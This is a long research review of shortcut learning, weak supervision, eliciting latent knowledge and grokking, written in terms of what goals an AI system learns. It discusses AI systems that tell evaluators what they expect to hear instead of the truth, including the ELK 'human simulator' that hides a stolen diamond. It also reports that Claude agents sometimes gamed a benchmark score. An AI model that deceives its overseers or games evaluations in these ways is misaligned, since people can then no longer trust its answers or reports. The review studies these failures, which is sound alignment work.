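Qiu and colleagues tested this on strings of bits. The core and shortcut features were parities of separate groups of bits. Parities of more bits take longer to learn, and in a typical run the core feature used ten bits and the shortcut used four. The networks trained on new examples throughout, so memorizing could not help.

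Networks generally learned the core feature more slowly when the shortcut was simpler, but even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature caused a delay. Raising the shortcut's correlation with the label made little difference up to a threshold, beyond which the delay grew steeply. The networks still learned the core feature perfectly when the shortcut was right 99% of the time. With limited data, however, slower learning also led to worse final performance.

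The networks developed two largely separate groups of hidden units, one for the shortcut and one for the core feature. When the correlation was high, the shortcut units kept their weights long after the networks had learned the core feature, even with regularization, but those weights shrank when the correlation was around 60%.

Shortcuts stay in the network because giving them some influence lowers the loss slightly, unless the network is infinitely confident in the core feature. For a shortcut that is right 90% of the time, the best contribution to the output is about 2.2 before the network learns the core feature, and it never falls below about 1.1, however confident the network becomes. A contribution of that size wouldn't change the answer when the core feature is clear, but it could when the core feature is faint. Retraining the last layer on balanced data works mainly by reducing the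 weights on the shortcut units.

Theoretical work has also asked which feature a network learns first. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, show that, in the same kind of simplified wide network, the shortcut leads early in training if

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and core features, and α is the share of examples on which the shortcut is right. If α is 0.95, the shortcut needs to be only about 11% stronger than the core feature. If α is 0.75, it has to be twice as strong. While the condition holds, the expected loss starts to fall on examples that fit the shortcut and to rise on the others.

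"Strength" is left undefined, so the inequality can't predict which of two new features a network will use until someone finds a way to measure it. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a measurable quantity, the ratio of a feature's noise to its size. If the shortcut's ratio is a tenth of the core feature's, at a certain point early in training the core feature contributes at most about 0.14 to an output whose target is 1. Both results are about early training, so they don't rule out the core feature catching up later.

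### From features to goals

All of these experiments used classifiers, so applying their results to the goals of an AI system is partly an analogy. They do show that a network can represent the intended concept accurately and still act on a proxy. If a model can explain what its designers want, or if researchers can read the intended concept from its internal activity, that shows only that the model represents the concept. The Waterbirds network would have passed a similar test while misclassifying most examples in the worst group.

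This weakens one argument for optimism about scale, that more capable models will understand our intentions better and therefore pursue them. Models may well understand our intentions better as they scale, but it doesn't follow that they will pursue them. Whether larger networks rely less on shortcuts is a separate experimental question.

Gradient starvation can prevent a network from learning a concept, but a pretrained model that has already learned the concept from other data may only need to give it more weight. In the image experiments, a small amount of balanced data was often enough. But the researchers already knew what the shortcut was and had labeled examples on which it failed. The designers of an AI system may have neither, especially if the proxy has agreed with the intended goal throughout training. In that case, the intended concept is also most likely to be missing or hard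 to recover.

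## 2020–2025: whether adding parameters strengthens or weakens reliance on the shortcut

A larger network might rely on a shortcut less, because it can represent harder features, or more, because it has a stronger bias toward simple solutions. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this by varying model size on Waterbirds and CelebA. They measured worst-group error, the error rate on the group where a model does worst. Each dataset has four groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut, and some are tiny. For example, only 56 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images show a waterbird on land.

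Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so those 56 images have little effect on it. Sagawa and colleagues used a reweighted objective, which divides the loss on each example by its group's share of the training data. This multiplies the loss on each image of a waterbird on land by about 86 and gives all four groups equal weight. The method requires a group label for every training example.

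For CelebA, the researchers trained a ResNet10 image network at widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed each photograph through a fixed, pretrained network, computed up to 10,000 random combinations of its outputs ("random features"), and trained only a linear classifier on those features. They also made a synthetic dataset in which the shortcut was right for 90% of the examples and the core feature was much noisier.

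| Worst-group test error | Best small model, reweighted | Models with an exact fit, reweighted | Ordinary training, all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% (width 1) | over 60% | over 50% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% (90 random features) | 42.4% at best | about 44% |
| Synthetic data | 28.5% | about 55% | over 48% |

Average test error fell as the models grew, as in the double descent experiments, so anyone choosing a model by average error alone would have picked one that did worst on the rare groups. The best small models misclassified some rare-group images even in training (12.4% on CelebA and 17.7% on Waterbirds). The large models made no errors on these groups in training but misclassified many new images from them.

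In the synthetic data, the harm from adding parameters disappeared when the researchers replaced the shortcut with noise, made the groups equal in size, or made the shortcut less informative than the core feature.

### Why memorizing a few exceptions can be cheaper

The proposed explanation is that large models are biased toward the solution with the smallest weight norm, and that memorizing examples increases the norm. A hypothetical case shows how this bias can favor the shortcut.

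Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples. The shortcut matches the label on 990 of them. The core feature is noisy and matches on 950, including all ten exceptions to the shortcut. Both features take the value 1 or −1. A large model also has a private feature for each training example, which is 1 for that example and 0 for all others. These private features represent incidental details, such as the exact pattern of leaves in one photograph. As in the four-bit example, the output must have the correct sign and be at least 1 away from zero.

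- **Using the shortcut:** A weight of 1 on the shortcut is enough for 990 examples. Each of the ten exceptions starts at 1 on the wrong side, so its private feature needs a weight of 2. The squared norm is 1 + 10 × 2² = 41.
- **Using the core feature:** A weight of 1 on the core feature is enough for 950 examples, and the other 50 each need a private weight of 2. The squared norm is 1 + 50 × 2² = 201.

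The solution with the smallest squared norm, about 34, puts a weight of about 0.83 on the shortcut and 0.17 on the core feature. It still follows the shortcut whenever the two disagree. The private weights correct the ten exceptions in training but don't help with new images, so the model mislabels a new waterbird on land.

A small model with no private features cannot fit every example. Under the reweighted objective, the ten exceptions count for half of the total, so a rule based on the shortcut has a weighted error of 50%, against about 2.5% for the core feature. The small model therefore does better with the core feature. Under ordinary training, the error is 1% for the shortcut and 5% for the core feature, so even a small model relies on the shortcut. This fits the last column of the table, where ordinary training did badly at every size.

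Reweighting stops working for the large model because the model can reduce the loss on every example to almost zero, whatever the weights. In the linear case, training reaches the same minimum-norm solution with or without reweighting. The Waterbirds results are consistent with this, since the large reweighted models did about as badly as models with ordinary training.

Sagawa and colleagues proved a general version of this result for linear models. The squared norm of the solution that uses the shortcut grows with the number of training examples where the shortcut fails, while that of the solution that uses the core feature grows with the size of the whole training set. With enough noise features, worst-group error is at least 2/3, and without them it can be below 1/4. But the theorem assumes that the shortcut is right on at least 99.95% of the training data, a higher share than in either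 image dataset.

In this account, the harm comes from a simplicity bias, measured by weight norm. However, the model favors the shortcut over the core feature because the core feature is noisy, not because it is complex. The paper leaves to future work the possibility that a model could also favor the shortcut when the core feature is accurate but complex.

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, studied a related case in which the core feature is reliable but weak. The shortcut was right 90% of the time and had five times the scale of the core feature. When the inputs contained no noise specific to each example, a model trained in the ordinary way learned the shortcut first, then moved to the core feature to fix the exceptions. With such noise, the model memorized the exceptions and kept using the shortcut. So a shortcut with exceptions may do little lasting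 harm unless the model can also memorize the exceptions.

Real networks show some evidence of this memorization. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, then switched off up to three of the internal channels that most affected the loss on each group. This changed training accuracy by as much as 12 points in the rare groups, but by only about 2 points in the common ones. Test accuracy changed much less, which suggests that those channels stored particular training images. But the network had fitted only 48% and 70% of the two rare groups before any channels were switched off, so this is weak evidence about models that memorize every exception.

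The explanation also suggests a remedy, which is to delete data from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. If we keep only ten of the 990 ordinary examples in the made-up case, the shortcut still has ten exceptions and a penalty of 41, while the core feature has about one exception and a penalty of 5. Sagawa and colleagues balanced CelebA this way, keeping 3.4% of the data. A large model then reached 15.1% worst-group error, compared with 25.6% for the best small model trained on all the data, and its average error was about the same. With the groups balanced, larger models had lower worst-group and average error than smaller ones.

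### Larger models under ordinary training

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, reached a more favorable conclusion about size. They used ordinary training, reasoning that designers often don't know the groups. They tested several families of image networks and BERT, a language model. Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, they used MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which words like "never" often signal a contradiction.

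Larger models did no worse on the rare groups, and sometimes did better. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet152 had about 18% lower worst-group error than a pretrained ResNet18. Larger pretrained BERT models also did better on MultiNLI. On CelebA, size made almost no difference even with pretraining. When the same kinds of network were trained from scratch, size made little difference on any dataset.

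These gains are modest compared with those from the worst-group method described earlier, which needs group labels. Pham and colleagues list worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 39.5% without that method and 84.6% with it.

Much of the disagreement with Sagawa and colleagues comes from the difference in training objective. In their 2020 experiments, increasing model size did harm by canceling the benefit of reweighting, which ordinary training doesn't use. When Pham and colleagues repeated the random-feature experiment on Waterbirds without reweighting, worst-group error fell at first and then stayed near 50% beyond about 1,000 features. Both teams therefore agree that larger models do not become much worse under ordinary training, though the error remains high.

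Pretraining and architecture probably account for the gains. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues kept the pretrained network fixed and added random combinations of its outputs, which gave the classifier more room to memorize but no new information about birds. A pretrained ResNet152 has more parameters than a ResNet18, but it may also have learned better bird features during pretraining. In the made-up case, better features would mean fewer exceptions to the core feature. If the exceptions fell from 50 to five, the total for the core solution would be 21, about half that of the shortcut solution. This explanation is plausible, but Pham and colleagues did not separate the effect of extra parameters from that of better pretrained features, and it does not explain why results on CelebA did not improve.

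In *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation*, Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021) provide evidence that large models have useful features even when they do badly on rare groups. When they retrained only the last layer, or changed only the decision threshold for each group, larger models could do better on the worst group. This agrees with the later finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that networks often represent a core feature without relying on it.

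LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, showed that the result also depends on how researchers balance the classes (for example, blond and non-blond), which requires class labels but not group labels. They fine-tuned pretrained models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters, without stopping early. With a suitable balancing method, larger models did better on the worst group, by up to 12 percentage points among models that fitted the training data exactly and up to 40 among those that did not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, larger models did no better on that group or did worse.

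The suitable method depended on the dataset. Deleting examples from the larger class helped on CelebA but hurt on Waterbirds, where it removed most of the already rare landbirds on water. Repeating examples from the smaller class, or giving them more weight, worked at first on CelebA and CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity, but as training continued, worst-group accuracy collapsed to about the level reached without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues think the models overfitted the few examples they saw repeatedly. If so, longer training undid the correction much as increasing model size had in 2020.

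The same researchers repeated some of Pham and colleagues' ResNet experiments with balanced classes. With balancing, larger models improved much more on Waterbirds. On CelebA, balancing raised worst-group accuracy at every size but did not change the trend.

### A theory of shortcut reliance in regression

The minimum-norm argument depends on memorized exceptions, but a preference for small weights can produce shortcut reliance without them. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) analyzes models that predict a number instead of a class. The true answer depends only on the core feature and some noise, and the shortcut is correlated with the core feature. Bombari and Mondelli measure reliance on the shortcut by replacing the core part of an input with one from an unrelated example, then computing the covariance between the model's new output and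 the original answer. Only the shortcut still carries information about that answer, so a model that ignores the shortcut scores zero.

With more training examples than inputs and no penalty on the weights, linear regression relies on the shortcut by zero on average. Adding a penalty changes this. Suppose that there is one core feature and one shortcut, both with variance 1, and that their correlation is α. If the answer equals the core feature and there is plenty of data, a penalty of strength τ gives the shortcut a weight of

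ατ / ((1 + τ)² − α²)

With α = 0.9, the shortcut's weight is 0 when there is no penalty and about 0.23 when τ is 0.1. It peaks at about 0.31 when τ is 0.44, then falls to 0.07 when τ is 10, because a very strong penalty shrinks every weight. A moderate penalty increases the weight on the shortcut because splitting weight between two correlated features lowers the norm. At τ = 0.1, the squared norm falls from 1 to 0.58, while the squared error rises by only about 0.015.

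In this theory, a shortcut is simple if most of its variation lies in a few directions, as with a mostly blue background. When Bombari and Mondelli altered the backgrounds in photographs of boats and trucks to spread the backgrounds' variation more evenly, the models relied on the backgrounds less.

Reducing reliance on the shortcut can also raise the test loss. With limited, noisy data, some penalty usually lowers the test loss. Bombari and Mondelli prove, under certain conditions on the data, that the penalty with the lowest test loss lies in a range where reliance is positive and still increasing as the penalty grows. The shortcut is useful here because the test data has the same correlations as the training data. A designer who tunes the penalty for the best test score will therefore choose a model that relies on the shortcut to some extent.

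To study size, the authors used random features again. They proved that when the number of parameters p is much larger than the number of examples n, the model behaves like linear regression with an effective penalty of

(2d / μ₁²) × (μ̃² / n + λ / p)

where 2d is the number of inputs, λ is the penalty the designer chose, and μ₁ and μ̃ measure the linear and nonlinear parts of the model's activation function. As p grows, the term with λ disappears but the term with n remains. A very large model therefore acts as if it had a penalty even when the designer sets none, and adding still more parameters does not raise that penalty.

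The activation function can affect reliance on the shortcut more than enlarging the model further does. When no penalty was set, a model using the common tanh function had an effective penalty of about 0.05 and relied on the shortcut, while a model with a nearly linear function had an effective penalty of about 0.005 and hardly relied on it.

This may help explain why size made so little difference under ordinary training from scratch, although the theorem covers only regression models far past the point of exact fit. The theorem also seems to conflict with the 2020 finding that a strong weight penalty reduced worst-group error in large models, but those models used the reweighted objective, and the penalty kept them from memorizing the exceptions, so the extra weight on rare groups still had an effect.

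### Size comparisons in language models and reward models

Language models also pick up shortcuts by accident. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, a language model with public training data. Many coding exercises in that data used formal words such as "elucidate", and the trained model sometimes answered formally worded questions with unrequested code.

About 250 other training examples taught the model to reject false claims, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. The model then denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, apparently because the question had the same form. Adding examples that confirmed true claims reduced the false denials. The researchers also found cases where Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, leading models at the time, wrongly contradicted the user. Those models differ in much more than size, so the tests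 don't isolate the effect of size.

Other studies from 2025 and 2026 do compare models of different sizes, with mixed results. Reward models, which score answers to train another model, can keep their shortcuts as they get larger. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) tested reward models for images and text that could score well by reading only the text. The version with 8 billion parameters was more accurate overall than those with 2 and 4 billion, but all three did poorly on the hardest new data. Reweighting the training data to discourage the shortcut raised average accuracy on new kinds of data by 6.4 points for the smallest model and 10.4 for the largest. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that resistance to deliberate manipulation did not rise steadily with size either.

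*Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (2025) reports the result most favorable to larger models. It measured whether irrelevant features of a retrieved document, such as its format, changed a model's answers. Across Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger models were generally less sensitive to these features, though size helped little or not at all when a document's metadata changed. The researchers tested distraction by irrelevant details and did not train the models on a shortcut.

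*Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on a passage of new facts. The models answered questions less accurately when the facts came later in the passage, apparently because they had learned to recall those facts only after the text that came before them. Across four model sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the drop was steeper in larger models. In a separate test on an 8-billion-parameter model, more training steps did not remove the drop.

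### When size helps, harms or makes no difference

Adding parameters is most likely to do harm when designers give extra weight to the examples where the shortcut fails and the larger model can memorize those examples. If the groups are instead balanced by deleting data, adding parameters can help, provided enough examples remain. Larger size is most likely to help when the larger model has better core features from pretraining and the training data favors using them. Under ordinary training from scratch, size has usually made little difference to worst-group error, which stays high. The language model results are too varied to support a general rule.

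All of these conditions require a shortcut that sometimes fails in training. A proxy that always agrees with the intended goal has no exceptions to reweight or memorize. In the made-up case, a perfect shortcut would have a norm penalty of 1 and the noisy core feature would still have a penalty of 201, however many private features the model had. If the core feature were also perfect, the minimum-norm solution would use both, in proportions that depend on their scale. A shortcut with values twice as large would contribute four times as much to the output, and more capacity for memorizing would not change this. Size could still matter by changing how strongly the network represents each feature, but none of these experiments measured that effect for a shortcut that never fails.

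## 2021: honest answers versus predictions of what a human would say

When people supply the correct answers for training, they can easily create a proxy that never fails on the training data. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped develop methods for training AI systems from human feedback, described the problem in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021). In his example, a developer trains an AI system to make money for its owner and to answer questions about the world, such as why Alice has just wired $1,000 to the owner's account. People supply the training answers, and only for questions they can answer reliably.

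At least two policies fit this data. The *intended policy* is to answer honestly, using everything the system knows. The *instrumental policy* is to give whatever answer will score well (a form of reward-seeking), for example by predicting what a person would say. The policies agree whenever people would get the answer right. They differ if, say, forged bank records would convince a person that the money is still there, but the system can tell that it is gone.

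The reason for optimism is that honest answering may be natural to learn, because the system already has to work out what is going on in order to make money. It might need only a simple translation from its internal model of the world into language. Christiano had talked to machine learning researchers about alignment for seven years, and had the impression that many of the optimists expected some training strategy to make smart enough models generalize this way.

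### Two reasons for doubt

Christiano's first doubt concerns errors in the training answers. Suppose people answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions and get 1% of them wrong, in ways that a good model of people could predict. An honest system disagrees with 100 of the labels, and memorizing which ones takes about 800 bits. With a million questions and the same error rate, it would take about 81,000 bits. A system that predicts people fits all the labels without memorizing anything, so more data of this kind favors this system, the instrumental policy.

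Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a formal version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every system that does as well as possible on the training objective will reproduce the evaluator's judgments instead of answering honestly.

They also proved that perfect training feedback is not enough to guarantee honesty. In their example, a system learns from an engineer's labels whether pieces of code are correct. Even if every label is right, the system could learn either to judge the code or to predict the engineer's judgment, and the two would differ on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to spot. But this second theorem assumes that training doesn't favor any equally capable system over another. Real training has an inductive bias, so the theorem shows that honesty isn't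 guaranteed but doesn't establish how likely it is.

The second doubt is whether inductive bias favors honest answers. A system that makes money probably has to predict people anyway, and it can reuse the machinery for that to predict their answers. Honest answering may require new machinery to put the system's own beliefs into words. If so, the instrumental policy of predicting human answers could be the simpler addition to the network, even though "tell the truth" sounds simpler in English.

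### Why a larger model might be harder to translate

Later in 2021, Christiano described a related problem that arises even if the system has no other reason to predict people. In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, the AI system and the human have different models of the world. The human might think in terms of solid objects, while the system tracks small parts that can join and separate. To answer honestly, the system needs a mapping c from states of its own model to states of the human's.

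It could also use an indirect mapping. The system predicts what a camera will show, then works out what a human would infer from the video:

c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

Here s′ is a state in the system's model, and O′(s′) is the video the model predicts from that state. P gives the human's probability for each state s in the human's model, and O(s) is the video the human would expect from that state. If someone has hacked the camera to show a cat, c gives "the camera has been hacked" and c* gives "there is a cat in the room".

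*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) developed this into a research problem, usually called ELK. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after a given series of actions. A second part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal activity to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The reporter could be a *direct translator*, which converts what the predictor has worked out into human concepts, or a *human simulator*, which computes what a person would conclude from the predicted video. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the human simulator will report that the diamond is still in the room.

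A larger predictor adds the same number of bits to both reporters, so a simplicity bias favors whichever one needs fewer bits beyond the predictor. The human simulator must contain the human's whole model of the world and a way of drawing inferences from it, but this takes no more bits when the predictor is larger. The direct translator only has to find each human concept in the predictor's model, though its length may grow as that model becomes larger and stranger.

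As a made-up example, suppose the human simulator takes 200,000 bits to describe and the direct translator has to locate 1,000 concepts. If each concept takes 50 bits to locate, the translator needs 50,000 bits and is the simpler reporter. If a larger predictor uses less familiar concepts, so that each human concept takes 500 bits to locate, the translator needs 500,000 bits, more than the simulator. A stronger preference for short descriptions would then make the human simulator more likely.

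This argument depends on larger models having stranger concepts, which is uncertain. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a predictor that models the world in terms of rigid bodies, then molecules, then atoms, then fields. Each step takes it further from the question of how many people are in a room. They call the example unrealistic but say translation may already be complicated for existing networks. The opposite view is that networks tend to learn "natural abstractions" that people share, in which case a better model could be easier to translate.

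Christiano also doubted the comparison of lengths. The system's world model and the mapping c together mostly determine the human's world model. Specifying c might therefore save some of the bits needed to describe people, which would partly offset the bits needed to specify c. Christiano wrote that the argument "just doesn't feel that solid" and recommended working through specific examples.

### Penalties for complexity and computation

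Christiano and colleagues looked for training strategies that would work in every case they could think of. For each proposal, they tried to construct a situation, however unlikely, in which it would fail. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method can't be relied on in general, but give little evidence of how often it would fail.

One proposal was to penalize complex reporters, possibly through weight decay or early stopping. Another was to train a separate reporter for each narrow type of question. In the invented example, a translator that needs only ten concepts at 500 bits each takes 5,000 bits, while a human simulator may still need most of its 200,000. The counterexample is a predictor so large that even this narrow translator takes more bits than the human simulator. With ten concepts, each would have to take more than 20,000 bits to locate.

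Another proposal was to penalize computation, since a direct translator may be able to look up an answer the predictor has already computed, whereas a human simulator has to infer the answer from the video. But if the predictor has 10^13 internal variables, even a simple look-up may involve a great many of them. The computation needed to simulate a human might not increase as the predictor grows, if the training questions require only fairly easy inferences.

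This counterexample is weaker than the first. The translator can reuse the predictor's reasoning, and that advantage may grow as the predictor does. Some inferences, such as working out the contents of an encrypted message, are too hard for any human simulator, but those cases may not help because the predictor couldn't make the inferences either. Christiano and colleagues left open the possibility of a training set with inferences hard enough that answering honestly would take less computation than simulating a human. Size could therefore favor either reporter, depending on whether description length or computation matters more in training.

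They also tried penalizing reporters that rely on the last things the predictor computes. The predictor may compute that the diamond has been stolen long before it computes what the camera will show, so the honest reporter, the direct translator, can answer earlier. The counterexample is a thief who first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the thief has rigged the camera, a reporter can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will steal it. A reporter that answers with what people will believe can therefore answer sooner than an honest one.

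### Weak supervisors and strong students

The closest large experiment came two years later, from OpenAI. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) used small language models in place of fallible human supervisors. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels. The student could learn the task itself or learn to predict the supervisor's answers.

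For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels. The *performance gap recovered* is

(student − supervisor) / (larger model with correct labels − supervisor)

A student scores 0 if it is no better than its supervisor and 1 if it is as good as the same model trained on correct labels. In a side experiment on image recognition, an old network with 56.6% accuracy supervised two stronger ones. The first reached 60.7%, compared with 63.7% when trained on correct labels, so it recovered 58% of the gap. The second was more accurate, at 64.2%, but recovered only 42% of the gap because it reached 74.9% when trained on correct labels.

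The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about ten million. Students almost always did better than their supervisors, but the effect of student size depended on the task:

| Task | Share of the gap recovered | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | share rises |
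| Chess puzzles | near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | share falls |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | about 10%, almost never over 20% | little improvement |

The researchers then added a term to the loss that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share recovered on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

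Larger students also agreed with the supervisor's errors less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to imitate the supervisor and the training objective rewarded them for doing so. This is some of the most direct evidence that scale can favor the intended rule.

Longer training had the opposite effect. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy against the correct labels often rose at first, then fell before it had gone through the data once. On the language benchmarks, stopping at peak accuracy would have raised the share of the performance gap recovered by about 15 percentage points, but finding the peak requires correct labels. With unlimited data and training, a student that fits the supervisor's labels perfectly would recover none of the gap.

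The result for student size may also depend on the supervisors being small models. The students had learned from much human writing but had not been trained to predict small language models, so the supervisors' mistakes were probably hard for them to imitate. In Christiano's terms, the students did not already have the machinery that the instrumental policy would reuse. Human mistakes may be much easier to imitate for a model trained on human text, and Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this could make their results too optimistic.

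The researchers tested this with artificial supervisors. In one test, the supervisor was a simple classifier that used some of the student's own features, so the student could imitate it perfectly. Students did little better than this supervisor. When the researchers flipped labels at random to give the same error rate, students did much better than their labels. In another test, all the errors fell on the longest questions, and students learned that pattern much faster than they learned a real weak model's errors.

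The students' internal activity often contained more information about the correct answers than their outputs showed. On some of the language benchmarks, the researchers fine-tuned models on weak labels and then used correct labels to fit a linear classifier to the models' internal activity. The classifier's average accuracy was 78%, compared with 72% for a classifier fitted to the original models and 82% for models fully fine-tuned on correct labels. This resembles what Kirichenko and colleagues found when they retrained the last layers of image networks.

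Training on correct answers to easy questions did not always help models answer hard ones. Models fine-tuned on easy chess puzzles did better on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did about the same as models without fine-tuning, or slightly worse. The labels were correct, as in Christiano's basic proposal. But the test measured chess skill, so a failure on a hard puzzle need not mean that the model represented the right move internally and output a different one.

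### Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026

Later theory supports the idea that students do better when they cannot easily copy the supervisor's errors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reviews earlier results of this kind, including a framework in which the student's advantage comes from being unable to fit the supervisor's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that in regression, under certain assumptions, the student beats its supervisor by at least the amount they disagree. It also warns that too much training makes the student overfit the supervisor's labels.

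A supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to how good its student will be. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows, for a class of simple models, that a student inherits only the part of its supervisor's errors that the student can express, so two equally accurate supervisors can produce students of very different quality. This makes the effect of size harder to predict, because a larger student may have better features for the task but may also be able to express more of the supervisor's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds that, in linear models, the outcome depends on both the student's width and the number of examples the supervisor labels.

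Better methods can recover much more of the gap, at least on one benchmark. In 2026 Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described a test in which a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model supervised a 4-billion-parameter one. Two human researchers spent a week on existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Claude agents recovered 97% after five more days, for about $18,000. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production. Anthropic also found that the agents had sometimes gamed the score in ways it had not expected.

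Another approach avoids the errors behind Christiano's first doubt by not using human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a way to draw out what a pretrained model already knows without external supervision. A version of the Claude 4 Sonnet assistant trained this way performed about as well as one trained with human supervision. The method did much better than human supervision at guessing an author's gender from a writing sample, a task at which language models far outperform people.

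Without labels, however, a method needs some other way to pick out the truth from everything the model represents. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual test datasets make this too easy, partly because no other feature in them is more prominent to the model than truth. They built datasets without this advantage, and others with unbalanced training examples or questions that had no well-defined answer. They tested unsupervised methods and methods that train on easy questions to get good answers to hard ones. None was reliable on any of the three challenges, and combining methods helped only partly. In a model trained on human text, what a person would say could easily be more prominent than what is true.

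## 2022 onwards: what the delayed shift from memorizing to generalizing shows

In the weak-supervisor experiments, longer training often made students worse, because they copied more of the supervisor's mistakes. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported small networks that improved greatly with longer training. These networks memorized their training data, did badly on everything else for a very long time, and then learned the underlying rule. They named this "grokking".

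The data came from tables of operations such as division mod 97, where numbers wrap around after 96 like hours on a clock. The division table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, and the network trained on a random half of them. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 12 comes after 11. The network was a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters.

The network fitted the training half of the data in under 1,000 steps. The researchers saw very little generalization before step 100,000, and accuracy on the other half became nearly perfect only close to step 1,000,000. The rise took up most of the run, though it looks sudden on the usual logarithmic plot.

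The delay grew quickly as the training data shrank. For networks trained on 25% to 30% of a table for combining permutations of five objects, removing each further 1% of the data increased the time to generalize by 40% to 50%, while the time to fit the training data hardly changed. Weight decay helped more than any other change to training, and more than halved the data needed compared with most of the alternatives.

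The networks did not learn some rules by the end of training. For x³ + xy² + y mod 97, they had only memorized the examples, even when trained on 95% of the table. A network can therefore fail to learn a rule even when its formula is short.

### The algorithm inside a grokked network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one of these networks had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers mod 113, using weight decay and 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It generalized after about 10,000 passes through the data. Its algorithm treats addition as rotation around a circle:

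1. Turn each number a into the angle 2πka/113, for a few whole numbers k (the "key frequencies"), and represent the angle by its sine and cosine.
2. Combine the sines and cosines for a and b to get those for a + b, using standard trigonometric identities.
3. For every possible answer c, compute cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which equals 1 when c is correct.
4. Add these values over all the key frequencies and choose the answer with the highest total.

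The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency would not be enough, because with 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer's 1. If all five frequencies count equally, that wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the correct one scores 5.

To check this account, the researchers deleted parts of the network's output. Deleting any key frequency made the network much worse, while deleting everything except the key frequencies reduced its loss by 70%.

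They could then track the algorithm as it formed by measuring how much the training loss would rise without the key frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the network depended increasingly on those frequencies, although its ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Test loss fell only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the rest of the memorized solution. So a network can change the rule it relies on with no visible change in either loss.

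These networks did not grok without regularization (a pressure against complicated solutions). Weight decay worked, and so did dropout, which switches off random units during training, at two of the settings Nanda and colleagues tried. A penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights also rewards a kind of simplicity, but it never led to the general rule. They suspect that this penalty pushes the network to use few units, while the rotation algorithm needs to spread its computation over many.

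### Why the general rule can win

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, offer the most thoroughly tested explanation. They use "circuit" for an internal mechanism that produces answers, and call a circuit *efficient* if it produces confident answers with a small weight norm. Training with weight decay minimizes

prediction loss + (α/2) × (weight norm)²

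where α sets the strength of the weight decay. The explanation then goes as follows:

1. The network quickly learns a circuit that memorizes the training data. Training accuracy is perfect and test accuracy is poor.
2. Prediction loss is low but never zero, and more confident answers would lower it further. Those need larger weights, which weight decay opposes, so the two pressures reach a balance.
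3. Meanwhile a general circuit forms slowly. If it is more efficient, it gives equally confident answers for less weight norm.
4. Training can now lower the total by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorizing one, and test accuracy rises.

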